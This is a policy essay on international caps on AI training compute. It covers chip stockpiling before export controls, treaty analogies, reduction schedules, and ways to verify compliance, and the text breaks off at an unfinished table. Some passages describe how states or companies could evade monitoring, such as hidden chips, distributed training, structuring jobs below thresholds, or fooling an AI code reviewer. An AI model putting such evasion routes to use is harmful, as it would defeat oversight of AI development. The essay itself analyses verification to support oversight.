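Unlike oil, compute can't be saved. Any hour a chip sits idle is lost, so owners have no stock to sell off before a deadline. Chips are more like the equipment in a version of the theory that Di Maria and colleagues mention in a footnote, where nothing is scarce but companies build polluting equipment before a policy takes effect. Whether companies would buy more or fewer chips before a cap depends on what it limits. If it limits single training runs, buying early carries little risk because extra chips can still earn money by serving customers. Under a cap on the stock of chips, new ones might soon have to be scrapped, so buyers would hesitate unless they expected an exemption.

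If a cap exempts existing models but limits new ones, developers will have reason to keep the old ones in service, even when a new model within the limit would be safer. US air pollution laws of the 1970s had a similar effect on power plants. They set strict standards for new plants and lenient ones for existing plants, and owners responded by keeping old plants running longer.

### Chip buying before US export controls

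Chinese companies have repeatedly had to decide how many chips to buy before a rule took effect. By the summer of 2022, the hedge fund that owns the AI developer DeepSeek had acquired more than 10,000 Nvidia A100s, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. The United States announced its first controls on AI chips that October. The fund had bought the chips for its own research, not necessarily because it foresaw the controls, but it still had them once the controls were in place.

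Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800, slightly weaker chips that complied with the rules. CSIS reports that US officials knew by December 2022 that these chips undermined the policy but did not ban them until October 2023. Nvidia's sales to China in the intervening year exceeded $9 billion, though that figure includes chips for non-AI uses. DatacenterDynamics reported that in August 2023, when buyers feared a ban, four Chinese companies had about $5 billion of Nvidia chips on order. The companies expected to receive only $1 billion worth that year, including about 100,000 A800s, so the ban came before most of the deliveries were due.

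Chipmakers in China hurried to buy equipment as well. The October 2023 rules also covered chipmaking machines and took effect a month after they were announced. China imported $4.3 billion worth of these machines that month, up from $2.4 billion a year earlier, according to customs data reported by Cao.

The December 2024 controls on high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need to work at full speed, show most clearly how advance notice can lead to stockpiling. US officials had signalled for nine months that the controls were coming. Grunewald and Akula (2026) report in *High-Bandwidth Memory* that Huawei and Baidu bought 6 million stacks of memory from Samsung in that period. In the month between the announcement and the start of the controls, Huawei and other Chinese companies reportedly bought another 7 million. The monthly rate rose roughly tenfold, though the second figure covers more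 companies. The 13 million stacks are enough for about 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. Some of the earlier purchases would have happened anyway, since mainland China already accounted for 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of 2024, according to the South China Morning Post.

The buyers were less successful in early 2025. Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion worth of Nvidia's H20, another chip designed to comply with US rules, in the first three months of the year, according to Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion*. Analysts cited by Fortune (2025) put H20 sales for all of 2024 at about $12 billion. In April the US government began to require export licences, and only several billion dollars' worth of the chips arrived in time, according to a source quoted in KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile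 billions worth of Nvidia chips*. A Chinese technology executive said the whole industry had expected the restriction. DeepSeek's success that winter had also greatly increased demand for chips in China, so fear of the restriction does not explain all the orders.

Grunewald and Akula conclude that governments should announce controls with as little notice as possible, even if some allies have not yet agreed. That advice suits a rule that one government imposes on another country, but not a treaty, because the states that would stockpile are the ones negotiating it. Negotiators could limit the damage by counting all chips, regardless of when they were bought, so that a stockpile in a declared data centre would gain its owner little.

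The analogy also overstates how much the world's total stock of chips could grow. Chipmakers can't double their output in a few weeks, so most early purchases shift chips from one buyer to another. Over a longer period, though, chipmakers can add capacity and developers can build data centres to house the chips. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and that the fastest planned for a one-gigawatt site is 12 months. Two years of talks would leave time for several such sites. A public negotiation could also show governments what AI means for their power. Scher and colleagues think that large secret government facilities probably do not exist yet, but that governments may build them once they recognise this.

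### The battleship Mutsu

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is an early case of states cutting a major class of weapons by agreement. The conference that produced it opened on 12 November 1921 with an American proposal to scrap 66 battleships and battlecruisers, in service or under construction, from the American, British and Japanese fleets. The ships totaled almost 1.9 million tons. Under the proposal, the three navies would also stop building such ships for ten years.

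The proposal would have let Japan keep certain finished ships but not unfinished ones, and the Americans listed the new battleship Mutsu as unfinished. Japan had commissioned it 19 days before the conference opened. The Japanese delegation insisted that it was complete and refused to give up a ship that schoolchildren had helped pay for. Japan kept the Mutsu and scrapped an older ship. To restore the balance, the United States completed two battleships it had offered to scrap, and Britain built two new ones. Both countries gave up older ships in return. The dispute still left the three navies with five modern battleships that the first proposal would have ruled out.

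Once the treaty was in force, the navies had six months to make the surplus ships unfit for war and eighteen months to finish scrapping them. The reductions went ahead, but competition moved to cruisers. The treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but didn't limit how many a country could have. The signatories began building cruisers up to those limits. A conference in 1927 failed to agree on numbers, and the United States, Britain and Japan didn't limit their cruisers until they met in London in 1930, eight years after the treaty.

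A compute cap would face both problems. Developers would argue over whether a model counted as finished, and they would have a stronger case than Japan did, because a training run produces a usable model at many points. A developer could declare one of these versions complete on the last legal day and keep refining it. A cap on training runs would also push competition into post-training, longer inference and better methods, just as naval competition shifted to cruisers.

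In other ways the comparison is too optimistic. A battleship took years to build in a shipyard that foreign agents could watch, while a large training run takes a few months inside an ordinary-looking building. Scrapping a battleship was also more final than deleting a model, because a developer can keep copies of the model on a few disks.

### The Montreal schedules

To protect the ozone layer, the Montreal Protocol of 1987 reduced in scheduled steps the production of CFCs, chemicals then common in refrigerators and spray cans. Developed countries froze their production and consumption at the 1986 level from mid-1989, and agreed to cut 20% from mid-1993 and 50% from mid-1998. In 1990 they agreed to end production by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and richer countries paid into a fund to help them convert their factories.

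When countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, the baseline year of 1986 was already over, so no company could gain a larger allowance by raising its output. Developing countries, however, had a baseline of 1995 to 1997, which gave them a reason to produce more in those years. A compute cap that based allowances on each developer's chip use in a future year would create the same incentive.

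The protocol didn't prevent stockpiling or smuggling. It limited production and trade but not use, so owners of air conditioners and refrigerators could store CFCs before 1996 and use them afterwards. Factories in developing countries could still make CFCs legally, and smugglers brought them into the United States and Europe, often labelled as recycled material. The illegal trade in the mid-1990s was estimated at tens of thousands of tonnes a year, compared with world production of about a million tonnes a year in the mid-1980s.

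If a few per cent of CFC emissions escape control, they do roughly a few per cent of the harm to the ozone layer. Under a compute cap, one hidden project might be enough to produce the system that the cap was meant to prevent. CFC emissions can also be detected in the atmosphere, while a training run has no comparable effect on the air. In 2018 a team led by the atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka reported that emissions of one CFC, CFC-11, had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year since 2012, and other scientists later traced much of the increase to eastern China.

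The chemical industry could also sell substitutes for CFCs that did the same job and did far less damage to the ozone layer. But the nearest substitutes for training compute are better methods and longer inference, which bring back the capabilities that a cap is supposed to limit.

### All at once, in steps, or after a freeze

Suppose two states each declare a million H100-equivalents and agree to cut down to 10,000. They can make the full cut at once, halve their stocks each year, or freeze their stocks at a million and start cutting later.

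| | Immediate cut | Halving each year | Freeze, then halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of adjustment | Owners idle or scrap 99% of chips at once | Spread over about seven years | Loss of growth at first, then as with halving |
| Time to build trust | None before the deepest cut | A year between steps | The length of the freeze, then a year between steps |
| Decisions a party can refuse | One | Seven | Eight |
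| Main risk | The parties never agree | A party stops halfway | Methods improve while the stock stays the same |

An immediate cut causes the largest losses at the start, but not necessarily over time. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a lab that must keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling without falling more than 12 months behind its original timetable. In one policy, the lab first puts all its compute into safety research and then follows its original development path. The lab's compute quadruples every year, so starting that path a year late takes an eighth of its compute instead of half and leaves the rest for safety. If safety research is only just productive enough for this policy to meet both limits, the modelled probability of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed. Customers lose all of the service's value in the first two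 years but only 13% of it over five. If safety research is as productive as the model's central assumption, the version with the smallest losses lasts 7.5 months, and customers lose 4.1% of the value over five years.

The model allows for some advantages of waiting, such as that safety research may become more productive as researchers get stronger models to study. But Gan notes that a late pause cannot undo dangers that exceeded the ceiling before the pause began. The saving to customers also depends on the lab's compute continuing to grow during the pause. A deep and lasting cut in chips would prevent that growth and make the later stages much slower.

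Governments could also shrink the stock by stopping production and letting old chips wear out, but most of the decline would come at the end. If sales of computing power grow 2.5-fold a year and chips last five years, about 60% of the computing power in use when production stops would be less than a year old. The stock would shrink by only about 40% in the first four years, and the rest would disappear in the fifth. Governments that wanted a steady decline would have to retire chips that still worked.

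Gradual reduction does more to build trust. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who would never trust each other with one large exchange may manage a series of small ones. Neither side risks much at each step, and a side that cheats early loses all the later exchanges. The early steps of a compute agreement need not be reductions. Scher and colleagues sketch one possible path in which the United States and China begin with a joint declaration, then exchange confidential data on their data centres, notify each other of large training runs, and test inspection methods before the cap takes effect. Each stage would give inspectors practice, but it would also lengthen the notice before the cap, leaving more time to rush training runs and hide chips.

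More steps also give states more occasions to refuse. If each of seven halvings has a 95% chance of going ahead, independently of the others, the whole schedule has a 70% chance of completion. At 90% per step, the chance falls below half. This calculation is too pessimistic if success at one step makes the next more likely, as Schelling's argument implies. It also counts partial success as failure. A schedule that breaks down after four steps still leaves each side with about 62,500 chips, instead of the million it would keep if states failed to agree on an immediate cut.

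A lot depends on whether each reduction takes effect automatically. If every reduction in compute needed new approval from Washington and Beijing, either could stop the process by doing nothing. Under the Montreal Protocol, the next reduction took effect automatically, so a government that wanted to stop had to break or leave the treaty openly. The parties could also speed up the schedule by a vote that bound even countries that voted against it.

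A freeze allows inspectors to count the chips before anyone has to destroy them. But a freeze on training runs alone would let factories keep making chips. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models two countries whose compute keeps growing while both comply, so a secret project could advance faster each year. The countries have to spend more and more on monitoring, until it costs more than the agreement is worth to them. If monitoring cost twice as much as Gan assumes, they would not cooperate even at the beginning. A freeze meant to last until trust develops therefore has to cover new chips as well, and the compute it allows has to fall as methods improve.

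### Why lower limits are more fragile

Ten thousand hidden H100-equivalents would add 1% to a declared stock of one million but would double a declared stock of 10,000, so each reduction makes the hidden chips more valuable. The gain in speed is smaller than the gain in chips. If quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress, as Gan assumes, a state with twice as many chips would advance about 40% faster, and a state with 1% more would advance about 0.5% faster.

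Nuclear strategists worked out this problem during the Cold War. Schelling argued that a balance between two nuclear powers is steadier when both have many missiles, since neither can then gain much by hiding a few more or destroying some of the other's. Jerome Wiesner, later science adviser to President Kennedy, applied this reasoning to inspection in 1960, arguing that as states disarm, they need more and more inspection to be equally confident that nobody has kept a dangerous number of weapons.

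The writer Jonathan Schell gave one reply in *The Abolition* (1984). He argued that countries in a world without nuclear weapons would still know how to build them, so a cheat would expect its rivals to rearm. Schelling was not persuaded, and in a 2009 essay he described a disarmed world in which a dozen countries had plans to rebuild their weapons at short notice and any crisis could tempt one of them to start first. The same dispute would arise under a deep compute cap, and its outcome would depend on how quickly the other parties could restart.

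Low limits make large violations easier to detect. If a million chips are legal, an inspector who finds a data centre with 10,000 has to establish whether they belong to the declared stock, but if only a few sites may operate, any other large site is a violation. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on this in 1987, when they banned all ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Inspectors could then prove a violation by finding a single banned missile, without counting the rest.

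This works better against new construction than against chips that a state hid before the agreement, because lowering the limit does not reduce the uncertainty about past production. Buyers had acquired roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. If the records of those sales were wrong by 1%, inspectors could not account for 200,000 H100-equivalents, twenty times the permitted stock in the example. Nuclear accounts have similar gaps. When the US government published a history of its plutonium stocks in 1996, its records and its physical inventory differed by 2.8 tonnes out of about 111, enough for hundreds of weapons. Hidden chips are harder to keep than hidden plutonium, because they wear out within years and use a lot of electricity when running.

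Relative advantage is only half of the danger. Scher and colleagues argue that risk depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. Whatever the declared limit, 10,000 hidden H100s at 40% of peak speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in three days and could supply the 246 million chip-hours of Grok 4's run in a little under three years. If the worry is that someone will train a system that is dangerous in itself, a lower limit does not make those hidden chips more capable, and it leaves fewer declared chips for a state to seize if it breaks the agreement openly. If the worry is that one country will gain a lead over another, the ratio of hidden to declared chips matters, and each reduction raises the reward for cheating. A government that fears its rival more than it fears the technology will therefore want to stop the reductions earlier.

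## Checking compliance from the first day

A government may fear what a rival could train on hidden chips, or the lead those chips could give the rival. Either way, it will accept a cap only if it can check that the rival complies. David Sacks, a top AI adviser to President Trump, thinks nobody could check this in China. *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes him as saying "we don't have trust and we can't verify".

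His claim covers four questions: how many AI chips exist, where they are, what their owners use them for, and whether anyone is continuing forbidden research. The available methods answer some of these much better than others, and some methods could start years before others.

### How long a violation takes

At 40% of a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s, an H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second. A group of N chips therefore completes a run of F operations in

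time in seconds = F / (N × 4 × 10^14)

| Number of H100s | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 5 years | 2,500 years |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 4 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 5 months |

The last column is for a training run the size of Grok 4's. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's chips ran at more than half their peak speed, which would shorten these times by almost 30%.

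The smaller run could finish before inspectors get in. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a member state demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but the inspected state may take up to 108 hours after the inspectors land to let them in. In that time, 10,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP with more than a day to spare. The inspectors would find no training under way, and the new model might be small enough to fit on a memory stick.

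Inspectors could enforce a cap near the present frontier by looking for training runs, which take months at that scale. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, they would instead have to monitor the chips before any run starts, which is why Scher and colleagues propose banning large unmonitored groups of chips.

No count of chips will be perfect. Plan A, by the AI Futures Project, gives 0.1% as the optimistic end of its range for the share of the world's compute that would escape monitoring. That would be 20,000 of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025. Together they could reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP in a day and a half, and match Grok 4's training run in two years. So even very good monitoring can't rule out a secret run at MIRI's limit, but it can slow a secret run at the frontier, which gives the other parties more time to find it.

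### Counting chips and finding them

Governments can start counting AI chips at the factory. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes that the leading chip producers hand over detailed records of what they made and sold. Governments would compare these records with the chips that known projects declare, then check further using satellite images and electricity data. This needs no new technology and should give a good estimate of the total, since so few plants make AI chips.

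Sales records are a weaker guide to where the chips are now. Epoch AI links a gap of about $3 billion in trade figures to smuggling into China. Scher and colleagues put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so $3 billion would buy nearly 100,000 H100s. The buyers probably spread their chips over many sites, but that many H100s in one place could repeat Grok 4's training run in five months.

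States may also hesitate to declare their chips. The United Nations (2025) observes that compute is contested because governments can deny others access to it, and some already do so through export controls. A state that expects more controls has a reason not to give its rival a complete list of its chips.

To find chips already in use, Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records and mandatory reporting with intelligence, public sources, power monitoring, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Large sites are fairly easy to find because they use so much power. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or roughly twice that including its share of the servers, network and cooling. A site with 10,000 H100s would need about 14 megawatts, which an electricity company would notice. A site with 1,000 would need about as much power as a hospital, and one with 16 would need about 20 kilowatts,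 which an ordinary office building can supply. Inspectors would depend on informants and luck to find the smallest sites.

A violator might try to avoid using a large site by spreading one training run over many small ones. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* argues that such an operation would very probably be discovered. The United States or China could inspect sites at random or on suspicion. Each additional site would give inspectors another chance to find the operation, and evidence at one site could lead them to the rest.

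A developer could also divide its work to stay below a reporting threshold, a practice known as compute structuring. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist) derives a detection method from what cloud companies can realistically observe about their customers. The conclusion is encouraging for rented chips, but the method helps much less against a government that runs its own data centres, because it depends on a provider willing to report its customer.

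### Telling training from inference

Most of the chips that governments find will be providing services that people want to keep, so inspectors have to distinguish permitted uses from forbidden ones instead of locking the chips up. This is difficult because training and inference both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and they run on the same hardware. A power meter shows that a chip is busy but reveals little about what the chip is being used for.

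Modern training methods further blur the difference between training and inference. In reinforcement learning, a model first attempts many tasks, which is inference, and the developer then adjusts its parameters according to how well it did.

Training a large model differs most clearly from serving customers in how much the machines communicate. During training, server racks constantly exchange enormous files of parameter updates, whereas racks that serve customers mainly receive and send text. Several proposed methods restrict or inspect this traffic. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* assesses which of them governments could put in place securely with a year's preparation.

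| Method | What it is meant to ensure | Ready with a year's preparation? |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the fast links between racks | Racks cannot easily share large updates | Yes |
| Limiting each rack's traffic | Little more than text can pass | Yes |
| Recomputing a sample of outputs | The declared model really produced them | Probably, but the achievable accuracy is unclear |
| Wiping memory at intervals | No unapproved model builds up on the servers | Perhaps impractical |
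| Proof of work or of memory | Declared jobs account for nearly all of a chip's capacity | Probably, but nobody has shown a robust version |

The two readiest methods are also the bluntest. According to the essay, the existing prototypes would probably do little to slow training. Stronger versions of the last three methods could probably gain at least a year, if governments introduced them early enough. The essay first left open whether these could be ready at short notice, but a later note in it is more hopeful, especially about recomputation and proof of memory. Memory wipes are further from ready. In a first test, the engineering firm Amodo Design apparently needed about 24 hours to wipe a single rack, and the wipe missed more than 100 terabytes of the rack's memory.

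All five methods are easier to apply while training needs far more communication than inference. This is true of current algorithms, but researchers may find others that need less, and AI systems that do research could speed the search. Parties to an agreement that relied on these methods would therefore have a reason to forbid work on such algorithms. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* gives decentralised training as an example of research that states might prohibit because it endangers verification.

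### Disclosing how companies use their compute

Checking compliance with a cap on the share of compute that goes to research requires a different kind of evidence, an account of everything a company's chips did. Larsen and Dean describe how a company could produce this account.

1. The company logs each job, with the chip-hours it used, the type of chip, and the person or account responsible. Depending on the job, the entry also identifies the model, code and data.
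2. It converts the hours of different chips into one unit, such as H100-hours. Human reviewers and AI systems then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else, and estimate how many chips stood idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve.
4. An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

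In the illustrative accounts, 4% of compute runs classifiers that watch for misuse, 4% goes to research that does not improve capabilities, and 7% is idle. Another 2% serves customers but also counts towards capabilities, because the company trains on the results. Several of these categories are small, so an error of a few percentage points could hide a lot of compute. If the company used its "idle" chips for research, for example, its research compute would be about a tenth higher than it reported.

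Each disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 projects that the company did not count as capabilities research. The company would have to choose them at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it used. If mislabelled projects use 10% of the compute in this group, a sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one. If they use only 2%, the chance is 45% for a single disclosure but nearly 100% over a year of fortnightly disclosures. These odds assume that the log is complete and that a reader would recognise a mislabelled project from its description. The second assumption is doubtful, since much research serves both safety and capability.

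Larsen and Dean want false reports to carry a penalty. Companies could first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks required by SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. Later, the disclosures could go into financial filings or be covered by a new regulation with stronger sanctions. Chief executives and boards would then have a personal interest in checking their companies' figures.

Even so, Larsen and Dean consider the basic procedure too weak to verify a slowdown, because a real limit would give companies much more reason to cheat than a voluntary report does. Executives might lie, or employees might deceive their leadership. A company could get research done on computers outside its accounts, or mislabel capabilities research. Larsen and Dean claim that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6%, even under this pressure.

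The 6% figure is an estimate based on argument, and its importance depends on the cap. If it refers to a company's total compute, a company that reported using 15% for capabilities research, their proposed maximum, might actually be using 21%. If quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of progress, the company would advance about 18% faster than intended. The August proposal from the AI Futures Project left only 5% for capabilities. Under that limit, the same error would let a company use more than twice the permitted compute and advance almost 50% faster than intended. Stricter limits on the share of compute used for capabilities therefore require more accurate inspection, as do stricter limits on chips.

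Some of the error comes from the definitions. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that ambiguities in how companies count compute create loopholes. They want standards that are harder to game, work the same way in every company and country, and do not discourage precautions. A rule that counted safety tests towards the cap would discourage precautions, since a company could then train more by testing less.

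Most of the alternatives to a compute cap would need these audits as well. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, points out that an auditor has to establish both that the chips in view do what the company claims and that the company is not using any others. For example, Amodei has proposed a rule that makes a developer wait before it uses a new model for research. To enforce it, auditors must confirm that none of the company's internal jobs run the new model on any chip, and that the company is not using a model it has released to customers, or another company's model, to do its research. Even a rule that only requires safeguards fails if a developer can switch them off on hidden machines. Lifland exempts only extreme measures, such as turning the chips off, from the need for these audits.

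Total training compute and the split between training and inference may not be enough to verify compliance between rival states. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from MIRI, assumes that a government and all of its companies might cheat together. A domestic regulator can rely on employees, auditors and courts to help catch a dishonest company, but here they could all be complicit. Cankaya therefore wants evidence that identifies every computing job, and thinks the aggregate figures would not expose covert development.

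### Checking a ban on research

Limits on chips leave room for research into better AI methods, which inspectors cannot reliably detect by watching data centres. Barnett found that developers of about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed less than 8 H100-equivalents. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, published in June 2026, calls clusters of that size effectively undetectable. Scher and colleagues would let anybody run clusters twice as large without monitoring. A ban on such research would thus have to rely mostly on evidence about people, at least until an idea needed testing at a larger scale.

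Scher's paper lists 28 possible mechanisms for checking compliance and ranks whistleblowers first for detecting a secret state project. One model is the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid them more than $2 billion since 2010. Someone reporting a secret AI project would also need anonymous channels, and perhaps asylum for their whole family. Other mechanisms include interviews with researchers, searches under international warrants, and sting operations. The Chemical Weapons Convention already provides for interviews and short-notice inspections, but no state has ever demanded such an inspection.

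Inspectors could work on site at known AI companies. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. AI systems could search a company's code and experiment logs for forbidden work and report only what is relevant to the rules. Employees from different divisions could regularly sign statements that they know of no violation, so that a cover-up would require several people to lie in writing. Inspectors could also test a company's models for improvements that its declared work does not explain.

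These tools are at very different stages of development. Police forces and regulators have used warrants, informants and resident inspectors for decades. Software companies commonly use AI code review, but they use it to find bugs. Nobody has worked out how an outside inspector could confirm that the review covered all the code, or that no one had fooled the reviewing AI. Lie detectors are unreliable for screening, though Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt a closer look.

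Scher informally estimates that a credible ban would reduce effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10% of its earlier level. If algorithmic efficiency now triples every year, and the rate of progress is proportional to the square root of effort, as Gan assumes for research compute, efficiency would grow by 12 to 42% a year under the ban. The effective compute allowed by a fixed cap would then double every two to six years. A long hold would still need occasional cuts in the cap, but much smaller ones than without the ban.

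Automation could undermine this estimate, because a violator whose AI systems do the research needs few accomplices who might expose the violation. But governments can monitor AI systems far more closely than they could lawfully monitor people, and can forbid the release of models that can do AI research. The ban would be easiest to enforce if it began before such models had spread.

### Inspection and secrecy

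An inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to copy a rival's methods or learn its weak points. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argued in 2020 that this is the main reason arms control is so rare. For many weapons, no level of inspection reveals enough to reassure the other side without endangering the security of the inspected state. Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, among the great powers between the world wars, and between the superpowers during the Cold War.

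War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* gives an example from 1963, when the United States and the Soviet Union were discussing a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some on-site inspections were necessary. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. Each inspection would offer reassurance but also a chance to spy. The governments disagreed on other points too, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the only kind that needed inspections.

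With AI, inspectors might learn a company's training methods, its models' parameters and its customers' private messages. Even a short description can give away a valuable method. The article adds that progress on one part of the problem can worsen another. Better analysis of monitoring data would catch more violations but also reveal more about activities the agreement doesn't cover. If the parties restrict the data to prevent this, some doubt about compliance remains, which opponents at home can use to demand still more intrusive inspection.

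The AI Frontiers commentary proposes that American and Chinese inspectors work inside each other's leading companies, with read-only access to messages, code, work logs and records of chip use. Many companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes, so most of the equipment is in place. The inspectors could enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on research by AI systems working alone or a limit on how much post-training may improve a model. The commentary argues that exposing the companies' secrets to inspectors would change little, since employees move between companies and foreign spies can probably steal the secrets anyway.

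This system could indeed start sooner than any technical one, but the claim about secrets is weaker for the future than for the present. A slowdown is also meant to give American companies time to protect their models from theft, and mutual access to their laboratories would give up part of that benefit. A government might accept this if both sides stopped at a similar level, since stolen methods are worth less to a state that cannot use them. However, the side that is ahead would give up more, and its rival could use what it learned if the agreement collapsed.

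Cankaya tries to reassure the inspecting state without exposing the owner's secrets. In his design, small devices called network taps copy the traffic that enters and leaves each group of servers and calculate a hash of it, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the content but would change if anyone altered it. The inspecting state receives only the hashes, while the owner keeps the data. Later the inspecting state picks some of the hashes at random, and the owner has to supply the matching data to a sealed group of computers inside the owner's building. If the data do not match the hashes, the owner fails the check.

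Each side has its own computer in the sealed area. Both computers rerun the job and check whether it was what the owner claimed, and a verdict leaves the area only if their results match. The inspecting state learns that a job complied with the rules without seeing the prompt, the answer or the model. Neither side has to trust a chip that the other made. Cankaya considers this essential, because nuclear arms controllers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides could trust and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

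Cankaya's pessimism about trusted chips conflicts with part of his colleagues' plan. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have physical access at first, and would later replace many of their visits with tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips. If Cankaya is right, guards and inspectors will have to stay for the foreseeable future. His own design also depends on them, because somebody has to make sure that no cable bypasses the taps.

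The design also has to allow for false alarms. A mismatch could come from cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flips a bit. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of jobs a day. If one check in a million failed by accident, inspectors would have several unexplained mismatches every day. Treating each one as a violation would soon destroy the agreement, but if inspectors got used to dismissing them, a cheater could blame violations on faults. The parties would need to test the system long enough to learn how often it produces false alarms, and agree in advance how to investigate mismatches.

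Zero-knowledge proofs are another possible answer. They let the owner of a secret prove a statement about it without revealing it, which would make the sealed computers unnecessary. For now, such proofs take vastly more computation than the job they verify, and Cankaya keeps them as a fallback in case they become practical.

### A cap agreed before anyone can check it

Governments may well agree on a cap in a crisis, before better verification systems exist. Cankaya aims for a system that governments could install in weeks or months at less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, of the cost of the monitored hardware, but this system is still being designed. Taps on the lines that connect a data centre to the outside world are the closest to ready. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that their initial cost would be less than 0.01% of the cost of the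 site. Taps on the much heavier traffic inside the data centre would probably have to be installed in stages. New chips with built-in monitoring would take years.

Until then the parties would need a cruder rule that inspectors can check immediately.

| Stopgap | How inspectors would check it | Main cost | Preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down most AI chips | Electricity meters and visits | Most AI services stop | Very little |
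| Run only external inference | Auditors and whistleblowers | Research and training stop; unsold capacity stands idle | Little |
| Refit data centres for inference only | Inspection of cables and traffic limits | Training stops there, including harmless training | Up to about a year |

Shutting down chips is the simplest rule to verify, because an idle data centre uses little electricity. It is also expensive. At about $2 per H100-hour, the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 represents roughly $350 billion of computing a year. The parties could limit the shutdown to the frontier developers, who probably use less than half of the world's AI compute, but they would have to make sure that nobody used the rest for frontier training.

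A rule that allows only external inference would keep existing services running. The AI Futures Project believes that the US government could impose it on American companies with essentially no further preparation. If penalties were harsh, employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to enforce it, though the group would prefer auditors with the same access as a trusted employee. A company that uses half its compute for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, would have to sell the freed capacity or leave it idle. If every developer tried to sell at once, prices would fall.

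This stopgap is much weaker between rival states. An American engineer who reports an employer to the authorities can expect some legal protection, but a Chinese engineer who reports a government project to foreign inspectors risks prison. Also, an inspector who can see only that the chips are running can't tell external inference from the inference a company does for its own research. The rule would need inspectors inside the companies or an inference-only refit.

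The refit could begin with removing the fast links between racks and limiting each rack's traffic. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* considers both methods achievable within a year. Chatbots and coding agents would be largely unaffected, because they exchange mostly text. Tight limits would interfere with AI systems that produce or process video. Scientists who train models of proteins or the weather would need other sites, each with its own inspectors.

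The parties could use the three stopgaps in turn. Most frontier chips might stay off for the first weeks, then serve customers once inspectors had arrived, and return to a wider range of uses as monitoring improved. Owners would have a reason to help improve verification, because each improvement would let them use more of their chips. The essay estimates that governments would have two years to develop more robust security on the chips themselves if they prepared for a year beforehand and the first measures held for another year.

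Preparing early would cost little compared with waiting. At Scher and colleagues' price for an H100, the world's stock of AI chips at the end of 2025 would cost about $625 billion. Cankaya's target for monitoring equipment is 1 to 10% of the chips' price, or roughly $6 billion to $60 billion for the whole stock, and somewhat less for newer chips, which give more performance for the money. Even the higher figure is worth about two months of the computing that a complete shutdown would forgo. Despite their doubts about a slowdown, Fist and colleagues recommend developing verification technology faster, so that mutually distrustful governments could reach an agreement.

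None of the stopgaps can detect chips that inspectors do not know about. A state that hides 10,000 H100s during the negotiations will still have them after inspectors have fitted taps to every declared site. The parties would therefore benefit from starting to count chips during the talks, years before the first data centre is ready for more precise checks.

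## How much time remains to answer a violation

Discovering a secret project is useful only if the other parties can still do something about it. When the US government assessed the verification of START, its nuclear arms treaty with the Soviet Union, in 1989, it separated three tasks: collecting information, judging whether any cheating mattered, and having countermeasures ready in time. Gan applies the same reasoning to a pause in AI development. A leading country that has stopped keeps its lead over a secret follower if

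detection time + restart time < catch-up time

The response window is the time the follower needs to catch up minus the time the leader needs to restart. In Gan's base case, the follower starts six months behind and needs 12 months to catch up. Inspectors then have 12 months to find the project if the leader can restart immediately, or 10 if restarting takes two months.

*Agreements Have a Clock* builds this window into a game between two governments and calculates how long a mutual pause could last. Every payoff, cost and date in the game is modelled from assumed inputs.

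### What each government stands to gain

Both governments have agreed to pause capability research, and each now chooses whether to comply or to advance in secret. Both face the same payoffs.

| A government's own choice | Its rival pauses | Its rival advances |
|---|---|---|
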